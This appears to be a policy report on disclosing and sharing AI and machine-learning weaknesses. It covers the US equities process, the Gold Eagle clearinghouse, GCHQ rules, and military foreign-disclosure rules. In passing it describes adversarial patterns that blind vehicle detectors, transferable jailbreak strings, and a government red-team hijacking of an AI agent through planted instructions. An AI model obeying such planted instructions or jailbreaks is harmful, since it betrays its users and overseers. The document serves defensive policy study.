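The VEP exists because the government may not want to tell a vendor about a flaw, whereas a company that sends a flaw to Gold Eagle wants it fixed. The NSA takes part in both, so a company might reasonably worry that the agency would use the flaw before it is patched. The VEP charter's exemption for flaws meant for rapid disclosure suggests that such reports should not go to the board, but the charter is unclear about what an agency may do with a flaw while the vendor works on a patch. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) reports that, as of July 29, officials had issued no guidance on confidentiality or on how to take part. It would help if the agencies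 were willing to make a short public promise that nobody would use submissions for offensive operations.

Some critics see no need for the clearinghouse. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the software security company Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that the private sector was already "doing a great job". He would rather restore the staff that CISA has lost. Noah Ringler, a former AI policy lead at the Department of Homeland Security, asked why the government did not put more resources into existing channels. Three industry projects with overlapping aims had started within about a month of the launch. GovCIO's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* reports CISA's reply that Gold Eagle adds to private and community efforts and does not replace them. This reply does not address whether Gold Eagle duplicates those efforts. According to Johnson, a reporter at the news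 site CyberScoop, it was also unclear in August how the clearinghouse would work with the National Institute of Standards and Technology's vulnerability database.

Moussouris is more sympathetic. She thinks a body that checks reports, removes duplicates and sends fixes to everyone affected could be valuable. But she told Cybersecurity Dive that the CERT Coordination Center cannot afford enough analysts, and that a single store of unpatched flaws would be a "bug jackpot" for foreign hackers. The security risk would grow if Gold Eagle succeeded, because the store would hold more flaws. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, expects most people to keep reporting to vendors first and to use the clearinghouse when a flaw needs national coordination. If he is right, the store will be smaller but will contain the flaws most useful to an enemy.

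The legal basis was also uncertain. A 2015 law protects companies from liability when they share cyber threat information, and it was due to expire on September 30, 2026. A senior official told The Record that without a renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged".

### Flaws found by AI and flaws in AI

The word "AI" in the clearinghouse's description refers to the use of AI to find software flaws. The executive order refers to "software vulnerabilities" and does not mention errors in trained models. CISA's guidance, quoted in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, says that Gold Eagle handles "AI-enabled vulnerability reporting". The public documents describe no separate channel for weaknesses in AI models.

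Ordinary bugs in AI products should still qualify. A flaw in the drone's video decoder, or in the program that loads the vehicle detector, would be a software vulnerability like any other, even if an AI tool found it. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* relies on a legal definition of a security vulnerability as an attribute of hardware, software, process or procedure that could help someone defeat a security control. A model that checks faces at a gate is arguably a security control, so a weakness that lets a pair of glasses fool it might fit. The vehicle detector's trouble with patterned covers probably does not, because a model that looks for trucks in a field is not a security control in any usual sense.

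The analyst also could not send Gold Eagle his record of the covers as an incident report. Wiley Rein's lawyers note that reports of active incidents should continue to go through existing channels. For him, those channels are the military forms, which have no category for a deceived model.

A bill in Congress comes closer to what he needs. The text before the House Science Committee (2026) in June would support ways to report and track "artificial intelligence flaws" across sectors and consider them for a national database. It would also support norms on when to disclose them publicly.

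## Whether that process covers machine-learning weaknesses

The flaw in the drone's video decoder plainly belongs in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), but it is much less clear whether a pattern that blinds a vehicle detector does. If it does, other agencies help decide what to do with it, the default is to disclose it, and the board must reconsider every year if it chooses secrecy. Otherwise, the office that found the pattern can keep it secret indefinitely without consulting other agencies, and it will not appear in the yearly count.

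### The charter's wording in four cases

The U.S. government's 2017 charter covers "newly discovered and not publicly known vulnerabilities in information systems and technologies". It defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness in an information system or its components that someone could exploit or that could affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. It neither includes nor excludes trained models by name. In the table below, "text" marks an answer that follows from the charter's words, and "interpretation" marks one that an official could reasonably dispute.

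| Weakness | Is it a vulnerability? | Is it publicly known? | Does it fall under "no inherent security features by design"? | Is there a vendor to tell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding bug in a machine-learning library | Text: yes | Text: only once the maintainers know of this bug or someone publishes it | Text: no | The library's maintainers |
| New way to fool a commercial model | Interpretation: probably | Interpretation: no, unless the general class counts | Interpretation: probably not | The company, if it accepts such reports |
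| Weakness in a model built for the government | Interpretation: probably | Text: yes, once the contractor knows | Interpretation: probably not | The contractor |
| Weakness in an opponent's model | Interpretation: probably | Interpretation: no, unless the general class counts | Interpretation: probably not | Nobody the United States would tell, unless the model has a public base |

The library bug is the easy case. Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, reports that research presented at that hacking conference in August revealed ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for running language models on one's own computer. They included critical memory-safety flaws, which can let an attacker run his own code. If an NSA analyst had found one of them first, the agency would have had to submit it like any other software flaw. A fix may still not reach every product, because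 companies copy open-source code into their own software. Even if the maintainers fix the library in a week, a drone can keep flying with last year's copy, and its manufacturer may not know the copy is there. Attackers have noticed this opportunity, according to the headline of Tucker (2026), *Attackers are targeting open-source AI just as Big Tech is embracing it*.

The second case is harder. Suppose a company sells a vehicle detector to police forces and mining firms, and an Air Force laboratory finds a printed pattern that makes it miss trucks. The American definition seems to cover this weakness, because someone could exploit it and a missing truck makes the detector's information wrong. The *Communication Security Establishment Equities Management Framework Fact Sheet*, from Canada's signals intelligence agency, CSE, defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw that "allows access to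 an unauthorized user". That definition would exclude the detector's weakness, because the printed pattern doesn't give anyone access to anything.

Most of the argument would probably be about whether the pattern is "publicly known". Researchers have published on fooling image classifiers for more than a decade, and MITRE ATLAS lists the technique as "Evade AI Model". On a narrow reading, the weakness is new because nobody outside the laboratory knows that this pattern fools this detector, while on a broad reading it is old because anyone can look up the general class. The narrow reading fits how people treat ordinary software, where each new memory bug counts as a new flaw even though everyone knows that programs mishandle memory. An official who preferred secrecy could answer that each memory bug has its own cause and fix, while the pattern is one symptom of a weakness that all such detectors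 share.

*On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, 2021) suggests a way to separate the two. In a thought experiment about giving machine-learning flaws CVE numbers, the paper covers flaws in learning algorithms and flaws in "model objects", meaning particular trained models. A flaw in an algorithm can be well known to academics even though nobody has established that it affects a given product. On the broad reading, a single general entry in a public catalog could keep every later evasion weakness out of the process. That would be a strange result for a policy meant to favour disclosure, which is a good reason to prefer the narrow reading.

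The exclusion for devices with "no inherent security features by design" probably doesn't rule out the detector. It covers devices or systems with no security features at all, such as a video link built without encryption. The detector's makers may never have tried to defend it against deceptive patterns, but the product around it will usually have passwords and protected updates. The exclusion for misusing a device's normal features may be a bigger obstacle, because the person with the pattern is only showing the camera something to look at, which is what the camera is for.

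Even if the board decided to disclose, the company might not want the report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% offered no channel for reports. Some of the others would probably tell the laboratory something close to the words quoted in the title, that abuse risks are often inherent to product features.

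When a contractor builds a model for the government, the program office wants flaws fixed and can easily contact the contractor directly. The charter excludes flaws that staff find while responding to an incident and intend to disclose quickly. It sends flaws in NSA-certified, government-developed equipment to the NSA, but few vehicle detectors will have that certification. The weakness in the analyst's record of the patterned covers would therefore probably never come before the board. The contractor could still fix it in the next version, but that wouldn't help an engineer testing another company's launcher detector, because nobody has a duty to tell other vendors.

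The charter covers foreign products as well as American ones. Read literally, its default would favour telling an enemy manufacturer that its detector ignores trucks with a certain mark on the roof. The exception for an overriding national security interest avoids that absurd result, and agencies may well skip the submission altogether because no American interest in disclosure seems to be at stake. Skipping it would be wrong if the enemy had adapted a public model that American companies also use, because the weakness would then affect both sides, as the decoder flaw does.

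No agency appears to have stated publicly how the charter applies to trained models, and there is no known case of the board considering a weakness in one. The published totals do not list AI vulnerabilities separately. Public research on the process is limited in general, and a dissertation published by RAND describes itself as the first publicly available study to take a methods-based approach to it. Dempsey and Grotto argue in the Stanford working paper *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems* that federal cybersecurity policies should "expressly address" the particular vulnerabilities of AI. The charter could resolve much of the uncertainty with one sentence providing that a weakness in a particular trained model counts as unknown until its developer learns of it or somebody publishes it for that model or a close relative.

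### Four differences from ordinary software flaws

Even with that sentence added, the charter would have another problem, because it assumes that disclosure usually leads to a patch. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes four ways in which machine-learning weaknesses tend not to fit that assumption. The brief predates most of today's models, and some of its points hold up better than others.

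**Models are hard to patch.** A programmer can often fix an ordinary bug with a small change to the code, but a model gets its behaviour from data, so there is rarely one line to correct. Lohn and Hoffman cite the winning entry in a competition to make image classifiers resist subtle noise. Its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, it needed extra training on over a billion images, and the same kind of noise still fooled it more than half the time. They also note that OpenAI found a bug affecting GPT-3 but decided against retraining, which would have cost an estimated $4.6 million.

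Later evidence on language models supports the same conclusion. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues designed attacks tailored to each of 12 recently published defences for language models. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the defences' inventors had reported attack success rates near zero.

But a vehicle detector is much smaller than GPT-3. If the field retraining that US Central Command wants works, a unit could retrain its detector against one enemy cover in days. The unit would still have no general defence against covers, and the enemy could print another, but the partial fix might be enough for a few weeks.

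**Many systems will stay vulnerable.** A vendor may leave a weakness in place because no full fix exists, because retraining costs too much, or because the safer model would perform worse. Lohn and Hoffman add that protecting a model against one attack can expose it more to another. A defence that stops an enemy from hiding a tank may make it easier for the enemy to trick the model into detecting tanks that aren't there. They compare models left unfixed with Windows XP, whose users took on the risk after Microsoft stopped supporting it.

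This point has held up well, and NVIDIA, a manufacturer, makes much the same argument against giving such weaknesses CVE numbers. Telling only the vendor may therefore achieve very little. The commander who flies the drone needs to know, because he can send a second sensor or keep a person checking the pictures even if the model never improves.

**A weakness may affect only one user.** A phone that adapts to its owner's face could develop a weakness that no other phone has. Security staff can normally check a version number to see whether they have the faulty software, but that does not work if every copy of a model has kept learning. If each of the five groups in Central Command's trial of retraining tools adapted its own detector, the command could soon have five detectors with the same name but different faults.

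The opposite has happened with commercial language models. Millions of people often use one model hosted by its developer, so a single weakness can reach all of them, and the developer can change the model for everybody at once. Lohn and Hoffman's warning is therefore most useful for the military case, where units modify their own copies and nobody sees every copy.

Published demonstrations of attacks on models often work only in favourable conditions. Lohn and Hoffman give the example of a pattern painted on a mobile missile launcher, which fails if the detector recognises the launcher in just one frame, from one badly shaded angle. In 2025, DARPA was still making a similar point about battlefield attacks to justify its SABER program.

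That is too reassuring for two reasons. Online attacks have caused serious losses, as in the facial recognition case in ATLAS. An army can also benefit from a deception that often fails. The invented covers left more than half of the vehicles visible to the detector, but hiding the rest would still have helped the enemy.

Lohn and Hoffman conclude from these differences that disclosure should reach users and their security teams as well as vendors, and should emphasise precautions over patches. They note that some flaws currently stay secret because no patch is possible, because few people would install one, or because the software already has other known holes. In all three situations, readers who can take precautions could still use the information. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) reaches a related view, starting from established practice. It credits the standard process with success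 in ordinary software, where the US Food and Drug Administration requires it of medical device makers, but finds that the process faces particular difficulties with machine learning.

Their most debatable recommendation is to publish working demonstration attacks more readily. The reason is sound, since a unit with a modified detector can find out whether that detector is vulnerable only by trying the attack. They thought the risk acceptable because the attacks were so unreliable. That justification weakens as attacks improve, and a printable pattern that works in the rain would be as useful to an enemy as to a tester. For a military detector, it would make more sense to send the pattern to testers under restriction and publish only a general description.

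### The British rule for products that nobody can secure

GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, published its own Equities Process in November 2018, a year after the American charter. GCHQ does not disclose flaws in software that is unsupported or "vulnerable-by-design", a rule that bears directly on models that have no full fix. In a passage quoted by Lohn and Hoffman, GCHQ argues that repairing one flaw brings "no security benefit" when the software as a whole cannot be made safe.

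The reasoning makes sense for a cheap webcam with fifty security holes, because an attacker who loses one will use another. It works less well for a vehicle detector. Many patterns might fool the detector, but the enemy has put a particular one on his trucks, and a unit that knows about it can look for it. The British rule treats a fix as the main benefit of disclosure, so it gives little weight to the value of a warning. GCHQ doesn't seem to have said publicly whether it would class a trained model as vulnerable by design, which is a matter of interpretation.

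Other parts of the process leave more room for machine-learning weaknesses. WiredGov's *GCHQ and the NCSC publish the UK Equities Process* (2018), which carries the official announcement, describes a choice between disclosing a flaw and "retaining" it for national security. Under the criteria that Tech Monitor reproduces, officials ask how likely someone else is to find and exploit the flaw, what damage that could do in Britain and allied countries, and whether users could protect themselves without a patch, for example by changing a setting. An official who wanted to warn drone units could cite that last question.

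Specialists from the intelligence agencies consider each flaw first. If they disagree, the flaw goes to an Equity Board with members from other departments, and then to the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), GCHQ's defensive arm. Bailiwick Express' *GCHQ reveals process behind shielding software flaws* reports that a dispute can in rare cases reach the foreign secretary, and that a decision to keep a flaw secret must be reviewed within a year.

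SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process* reports that the NSA, which collects foreign intelligence, is the secretariat for the US process, while the defensive NCSC has the leading role in the British one. That could make Britain more likely to disclose flaws, although the NCSC is part of GCHQ. SecurityWeek also reports that each country exempts flaws shared by the other from its process. If the NSA passed GCHQ a way to fool a widely used detector, British officials would not consider disclosing it, even if British police used the detector.

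Britain doesn't publish how many flaws it discloses, but the Investigatory Powers Commissioner oversees the process from outside. The *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019*, from the commissioner's office (IPCO), says that its inspectors observed an Equity Board meeting that year and that the process always starts from the position that disclosure is in the national interest. The commissioner took on this role at GCHQ's request, and IPCO's *The Equities Process* explains that regulations made it statutory in December 2022. The commissioner could easily settle the question about models by stating in an annual report whether the process treats them as vulnerable by design.

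### When both sides use the same model

Keeping a weakness for use against an opponent is safest when only the opponent's systems have it. That was a fair assumption when each army wrote its own targeting software. Now anyone can download a capable vision model, train it further on pictures of trucks and put it on a drone. If American and enemy engineers start from the same model, their detectors may inherit the same weaknesses from it.

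An American laboratory might find a roof marking that makes the enemy's detector ignore a truck. The Army would want to paint the marking on its own trucks and keep it secret. But the enemy can experiment on the same public model, and if they find the marking, they can paint it on their trucks too. The American detector may then miss those trucks, and the crews will have had no warning because their own side kept the marking secret.

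Microsoft also explains that an attacker without the target model can prepare inputs on a substitute they trained. If the target is based on a shared public model, the attacker can skip this training because they already have a closely related model on their own computer.

Attacks developed on one model vary widely in how often they work on others. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) developed strings of text that made small open models answer harmful requests, then tested them on commercial models. The strings worked up to 84% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but about 2% of the time on Anthropic's Claude 2. One of the open models had been trained on ChatGPT conversations, which may explain why OpenAI's models were easier to attack.

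Attacks that use images seem to transfer between models less readily. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) tested more than 40 open models that read both pictures and text. An image made to defeat one model had little or no effect on the others, except between models with the same pretraining and starting point, or between different stages in the training of one model.

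Those exceptions are a problem for armies that build their detectors from the same downloaded model, because those detectors are related in the same way. The result may still not hold on the battlefield. A chat model processing a doctored image is quite different from a detector scanning a painted roof from two kilometres up, and heavy retraining on each side's own pictures could make two detectors less alike. Both studies also tested attacks on models that have long been superseded.

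An army can decide about one marking without settling the general question, by painting it on a few of its own trucks and flying its own drones over them. If the American detectors miss the trucks, the weakness is shared, and the people who maintain those detectors need to know about it even if the public does not. If the detectors find the trucks, the case for secrecy is stronger, at least until the next retraining. The charter does not require this test, but it takes a day or two and should be a condition of keeping any machine-learning weakness secret.

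### When secrecy pays

The choice comes down to a comparison between what secrecy gains and what it risks. Let V be the value of keeping a weakness for a year, and L the loss if a rival uses it against one's own side. Let r be the chance that a rival finds and uses it during that year, and m the share of the loss that disclosure would prevent. Keeping it pays if

V > r × m × L

and the break-even value of r is V / (m × L). With invented values of V = 10 and L = 100, a software flaw that a patch would almost eliminate might have m = 0.9. Secrecy then pays as long as r is below 10/90, or about 11%. For a model weakness that users can only partly guard against, m might be 0.3, and the break-even rises to 10/30, or about 33%.

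Under this formula, secrecy looks better the harder a weakness is to fix. This expresses the British rule in numbers, and it would favour keeping most machine-learning weaknesses secret. But the formula assumes that disclosure would destroy all of V, which requires the opponent to repair his model perfectly even when his rival can't. If disclosure lets him remove only 30% of his weakness, the loss is 3 rather than 10, and the break-even falls to 3/30, or 10%. At m = 0.9, the same correction gives 9/90, which is also 10%. When both sides are equally able to fix the problem, m doesn't affect the break-even.

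The formula also omits a point in favour of secrecy, which is that publishing a weakness tells more people how to use it. Suppose publication doubles the chance of an attack. At m = 0.9, the expected loss after disclosure is 2r × 0.1 × L, a fifth of the loss under secrecy. At m = 0.3, it is 2r × 0.7 × L, which is 40% more than under secrecy. Publishing a weakness that few users can guard against may therefore do harm even if the government has no use for it. A restricted warning to testers and drone units avoids most of that harm. It should also raise m, since these are the people who can change a sensor or a procedure. If m rose from 0.3 to 0.6, the break-even under the original formula would be about 17%.

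The best-known estimates of how often outsiders find the same flaw are for ordinary software, and they differ. Ablon and Bogart's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND study of a private collection of more than 200 exploits, estimated that outsiders had discovered about 5.7% of the flaws after a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris's *Taking Stock* (2017) looked at more than 4,300 flaws in products such as web browsers and Android, and put the figure at 15% to 20%. Both estimates are below 33%, but the first is well below the 11% break-even and the second is above it, so the conclusion could depend on which study is used.

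Neither number is quite r. Many of the people who rediscover a flaw are defenders who report it, so the figures are too high as estimates of hostile use. On the other hand, the data leave out rivals who find a flaw and say nothing. Both studies predate the AI tools behind the surge of new flaws that worries Daniel and his co-author, so the true rates for software are probably higher now, perhaps much higher.

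There seems to be no published rate at which weaknesses in trained models are independently rediscovered. An army could estimate a rough one by giving an independent team the same public model and a month to look for markings that fool it. If the team found the laboratory's marking, or another that relied on the same shapes, the laboratory would have good reason to doubt that the enemy needed much longer.

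### Reporting directly to the developer

Governments also employ testers to find weaknesses in commercial AI models and report them to the developers. The main testing bodies are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the UK AI Security Institute. Both work with companies under voluntary agreements, so they always have a vendor to notify.

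In September 2025, OpenAI said that CAISI's testers had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use websites on a person's behalf. The testers combined these flaws with an attack that hijacked the model, which let them take control of the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported it, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

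The security flaws alone would probably have counted as vulnerabilities under the charter. But the hijacking exploited the model's tendency to follow instructions planted in what it reads, and the charter leaves unclear whether that counts. OpenAI could stop this attack quickly because it had conventional flaws to repair, whereas repairing the model's tendency would have taken far longer. The testers needed expertise in both software security and AI, and an office that sorted its findings into those two categories might have missed how they combined.

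Anthropic reported in the same month that government testers had found a way past its safeguards that worked on many different requests. It rebuilt part of the safeguards to address the whole class of attack rather than block only that method. This partly answers Lohn and Hoffman's pessimism about patches, because a developer that can't correct the model may still be able to strengthen the system around it if it controls that system and gets a detailed report.

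Nothing public suggests that either finding went through the equities process, and the charter's exemption for flaws meant for quick disclosure would probably have covered both. The main advantage of this route is that the testers set out to get weaknesses fixed, and the developer hears about them within days, with enough detail to reproduce the attack.

The arrangement may become more secretive. The June 2026 executive order that created Gold Eagle also set up a separate framework. According to K&L Gates, it includes voluntary access to frontier models before release and a classified process for benchmarking them. Classified tests make sense for models that could help someone build a weapon or break into a power station, but they could also put findings about a model's weaknesses on a Secret network, where only the developer's cleared employees could read them.

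People outside government have a harder time reporting flaws. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* observes that even well-meaning users struggle to notify developers of a flaw, and struggle more to get anyone to deal with it. It presents a proposal by researchers at Stanford, MIT and a dozen other institutions for a system that would let outsiders report flaws and track what developers do about them. A military analyst could not use such a public system without permission, but a record of who had received a report and what they had done about it would be just as useful on a classified network.

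For the engineer with the launcher detector, direct reporting helps mainly if her detector contains a commercial model that one of the institutes has tested. The institutes are unlikely to test a contractor's detector trained on drone footage. The Pentagon could copy the arrangement by giving one team the authority to test every military detector for a weakness found in any one of them, and to notify each contractor whose model failed. The team would need access to detectors from different programs and companies, which would be harder to arrange than the tests. It would also soon find weaknesses in detectors that allied forces fly, and it could not simply contact those forces.

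## Releasing the information to allies

A British crew flying the same drone as the American unit that recorded the patterned covers might miss the same trucks. The American analyst could not simply send the crew his notes, because giving another government classified military information requires a formal decision called foreign disclosure. If nobody asks for that decision, the record can go unshared for a long time.

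In June 2024, Bill Streilein, then chief technology officer of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, told an online conference that classification remained a barrier to sharing data with industry and foreign partners. *DOD, Partners Find Data Sharing Challenging* (Vergun, 2024) quotes him calling this "more of a policy challenge" than a technical one. He was speaking about data in general, but the same barrier would apply to a record of an attack on an AI system.

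### Who decides, and by what tests

The basic rules are in the Department of Defense's *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations* (1992), a directive that congressional auditors still listed as a current authority in June 2026. The decision belongs to the part of the department that originated the information, which here is the service whose unit wrote the record. Its leaders delegate the power in writing to officials lower down. The official may release the record only if it passes five tests:

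1. The release is consistent with US foreign policy towards the receiving country.
2. It is consistent with American military and security objectives, including the protection of military secrets.
3. The recipient will protect the information about as well as the United States does.
4. The United States will gain at least as much as the information is worth.
5. The release contains only what its purpose requires.

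Britain should pass the first and third tests easily. The fourth would not require Britain to offer a record of its own in return, because the directive counts a stronger ally as a benefit. The fifth involves the most work, because the official has to decide line by line what a British crew or tester needs.

The receiving government must also accept conditions, usually through a general security agreement it has already signed. It must clear everyone who reads the record, use the information only for the agreed purpose and report any leak. It may not reveal the information to a third country, or even acknowledge having it, without written American permission. This rule, called originator control, lets whoever produced the information decide where it goes next. If Washington sent the record to Britain and Australia separately, on a strict reading neither could mention it to the other.

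A country that is not eligible for a given kind of information at a given classification level needs an exception, which the defence secretary, the deputy secretary or the National Disclosure Policy Committee can grant. The committee includes members from the State Department, the armed services and the intelligence agencies, and its vote must be unanimous, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General (2016).

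In combat, the directive lets the head of a US military command give an ally fighting alongside American forces anything up to Top Secret if their joint operations require it, and notify Washington afterwards. A warning could reach a British crew in the same sector within hours this way, but the rule would not help a tester in Britain, who is not taking part in the fighting.

Another rule requires officials to withhold specific information on a system's weaknesses to countermeasures until the sale, lease, loan or grant has gone through. This protects American forces if the deal collapses, but an ally comparing two drones would not learn about the covers until it had bought one.

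### Records marked for no foreign release

Two markings control most foreign access. NOFORN, for "not releasable to foreign nationals", bars a record from every foreign government unless a disclosure official approves its release. REL TO, followed by a list of countries, permits release only to those countries. A British officer with the right clearance and a need to know could read a Secret record marked "REL TO USA, GBR", but not the same record marked NOFORN. These markings are separate from the classification level, so even an unclassified document can carry one, as a sample in training material from DCSA, the Pentagon's security agency, does.

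If the covers record is marked NOFORN, the analyst may have added the marking because he was busy and it was the safe choice, without anybody considering whether to release the record to Britain. Readers cannot remove the marking on their own authority, and like a classification level, it carries over to new reports that use the text. To release the record, an official with authority over it must apply the five tests to a particular country, probably for the first time.

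Byman (2025), in *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners*, attributes the frequent use of NOFORN partly to the same lopsided incentives that encourage over-classification. Each agency also interprets the guidance in its own way. A foreign intelligence official told him that information from the official's own service was later marked NOFORN. US guidance calls for agencies to answer sharing requests within seven working days, but one American official said the process could take a day or a month, depending partly on how many agencies had to agree.

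Byman interviewed more than 35 current and former officials and experts, and many of his questions were about problems. His report is therefore good evidence of how sharing goes wrong, but not of how often it does. Most of the people he interviewed also stressed how valuable American intelligence was to them.

### Why a joint catalog stalls

Sharing a catalog with several countries multiplies the number of release decisions. If the Pentagon wanted to give 40 records to the 31 other members of NATO, and no standing policy covered the release, officials would have to consider 1,240 combinations of record and country. They would handle many of these in batches, but doubts about one country could still delay a batch.

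Combining records further restricts which allies can read an entry. If an editor writes one entry from two records, the first releasable to Britain and Australia and the second to Britain and Canada, Britain is the only ally that can read the full entry. If the editor adds a sentence from a NOFORN record, no ally can.

The directive also discourages officials from giving foreign governments reference lists and bibliographies. It says they should, where practical, delete references to documents the recipient cannot have, to avoid creating false impressions or attracting requests they would have to refuse. But a threat catalog is a kind of reference list, and an ally without one may not know what to ask for.

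Much of this delay is avoidable. GAO's *Technology Release and Foreign Disclosure* (2026), which mostly concerns arms sales, cites one official's estimate that over 70% of cases continue existing sales. A disclosure officer can approve those under existing policy. New technology tends to cause the long delays, and officials would probably treat the first record of a deceived detector as new.

The Pentagon could write a standing policy for releasing information about attacks on AI before the next request arrives. The directive already provides for a letter that tells lower-level officials what they may release, to whom, and what they must withhold. One such letter could let them release photographs of enemy covers and measured detection rates to a named group of allies. Officials would then only need to check each new record against the letter.

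### What auditors have counted

In 2016, the Pentagon's inspector general examined information sharing with the coalition against Islamic State. Disclosure officials said many intelligence staff marked information NOFORN by default, so releasing it to partners took extra time. The evaluation also found that operations repeatedly began before a policy allowed staff to share information about them. The published version blacks out the examples, so the public cannot tell how long partners waited.

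The DoD Office of Inspector General's *DoD Policy and Training on Dissemination Controls for Controlled Unclassified Information* (2026) sorted more than 100 unclassified documents from one originator into 40 types. Only 12 types had the required block of marking information. All 12 limited distribution, and eight were restricted to federal employees or to federal employees and contractors. The inspectors were worried about access for Congress and other agencies, but those limits would normally exclude an allied officer too. The sample is small and came from evaluations of military aid to Ukraine, so the proportion may differ elsewhere.

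Staff shortages add to the delay. According to GAO, the Navy was short an estimated 126 people for technology release and foreign disclosure, and six of ten organisations surveyed had missed review deadlines. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, officials finished some reviews for Ukraine in weeks instead of the usual year, but they relied on overtime and put other work aside. By May 2026 the department had completed 26 of 33 planned reforms. The reforms largely respond to complaints about arms sales and may make little difference to an analyst whose record nobody has requested.

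No public audit seems to show how often officials refuse to release records of attacks on AI. Auditors could find out, because the Department of Defense directive requires officials to log every disclosure and denial of classified military information and summarize the reasons for each denial. The log would not include records that nobody had requested. To find those, auditors could sample NOFORN reports on deceived detectors and ask the originators which allies they would have approved for release.

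### The Five Eyes and AUKUS

The Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) have shared intelligence for decades, and they cooperate most closely on intercepted signals. A senior British official told Byman that readers in London and Washington seldom know which country produced a report. The allies could easily share an intercepted transmission about Russian spoofing this way.

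One Five Eyes official said that sharing often worked better at Top Secret than at Secret, because of the allies' long history of sharing signals intelligence. A drone's video of covered trucks is a different kind of information, and the people who hold it may not have the same habit of sharing. The record of the covers, classified Secret, could therefore be harder to share than a more sensitive intercept. Pentagon staff need additional permissions even to share with these four allies.

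The five countries cooperate on AI security in general. In April 2024, their cyber agencies published joint advice on deploying AI systems securely. It is unclear whether they also exchange records of particular attacks on military AI.

AUKUS, the 2021 defence agreement between Australia, Britain and the United States, includes joint work on AI and autonomous systems. In the 2023 TORVICE trial in Australia, the three countries tested robotic vehicles under electronic attack. So they have shared at least one experiment on interference with autonomous machines, more than the other alliances have shown publicly. But a jointly planned experiment is easier to share than one country's failure in combat. An official involved in AUKUS told Byman that while arms sales and defence cooperation had improved dramatically, "intelligence has not kept pace".

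### NATO and MITRE's exploratory team

NATO members can exchange a Secret report through their common classification levels and shared intelligence network, but they don't fully trust one another. Byman cites the scholar Jennifer Sims, who argues that the least trusted member of a group generally determines the quality of what the others share. Some allies hesitate to share intelligence with Turkey and Hungary because both have cooperated with Russia. Large groups therefore often receive only broad reports. A broad report on the covers would still be useful if it included a photograph.

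NATO's research groups offer another route. In March 2023, MITRE's ATLAS staff started an exploratory team in Paris, led by Christina Liaghati and Keith Manville, which was meant to run for a year. More than ten countries and NATO bodies backed it and a sister team on adopting AI, according to Trifiletti's *NATO Leverages MITRE’s AI Expertise*. In DefenseScoop's *NATO taps MITRE to lead AI adoption and assurance ‘exploratory teams’*, Liaghati said her team was taking attacks already seen on industry and government systems and adapting them to how NATO uses AI.

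An early priority was to improve how threat intelligence is shared within the alliance and between large companies. Liaghati said executives at Microsoft and Google had told her they could not simply call a counterpart at the other company about a serious weakness that probably affected both. Her team was working on a protected way to pass on such warnings.

She hoped the team would grow into a research task group, a more formal body that lasts about three years. It is unclear whether NATO set one up, or whether members ever used the team to share information about incidents in their own forces. The public accounts date from 2023 and describe plans, so they show that the people running ATLAS understood the problem early but don't show that they solved it.

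MITRE proposed collecting reports, removing the names and sending the results back to everyone. Trifiletti points to an American aviation safety program that does this with data from industry and government. The method should work less well for armies. One airline's mistake is hard to trace among thousands of similar flights, but perhaps two or three forces fly a particular detector against an enemy who uses patterned covers, so an informed reader could still guess which force was involved. The editor would also have to obscure the sensor, the region and the date, but testers need to know the sensor.

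### Ukraine's data platform

Ukraine has different reasons to share. Its commanders sent allies their confidential figures on jammed shells because Ukraine needs its weapons to work and its supporters to keep supplying them. Ukraine also has wartime data that its allies want. Mykhailo Fedorov, who became defence minister in January 2026, has called this data one of Ukraine's "cards" in negotiations, according to OODA Loop's *Ukraine to share wartime combat data with allies to help train AI*.

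NATO and Ukraine opened a joint centre in Poland in February 2025 to draw lessons from the war. Fedorov took a larger step on March 12, 2026, announcing that allies could train drone software on Ukrainian battlefield data (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*, 2026). In Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, he describes millions of annotated frames from tens of thousands of combat flights.

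Allies can train AI on Ukraine's war data, but only on a secure platform. Developers send their training and validation code to the platform and "cannot copy or extract the data itself", Yurii Myronenko, inspector general at Ukraine's defence ministry, says in United24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI*.

On August 24, 2026, Britain signed an agreement that gives it access to the database of Avengers Labs, Ukraine's military AI platform. *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026) describes the first two projects, which will turn fibre-optic cables into sensors and develop low-power chips for unmanned systems. Neither seems to be about enemy deception. In late August, Britain was still considering whether to use the data to identify targets.

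Under these arrangements, allies receive pictures that could reveal an attack, but not necessarily a record of one. The pictures almost certainly include disguised vehicles and decoys. A British detector trained on them may learn to recognise a vehicle under a Russian cover, even if nobody in Britain knows that the cover caused an earlier model to fail.

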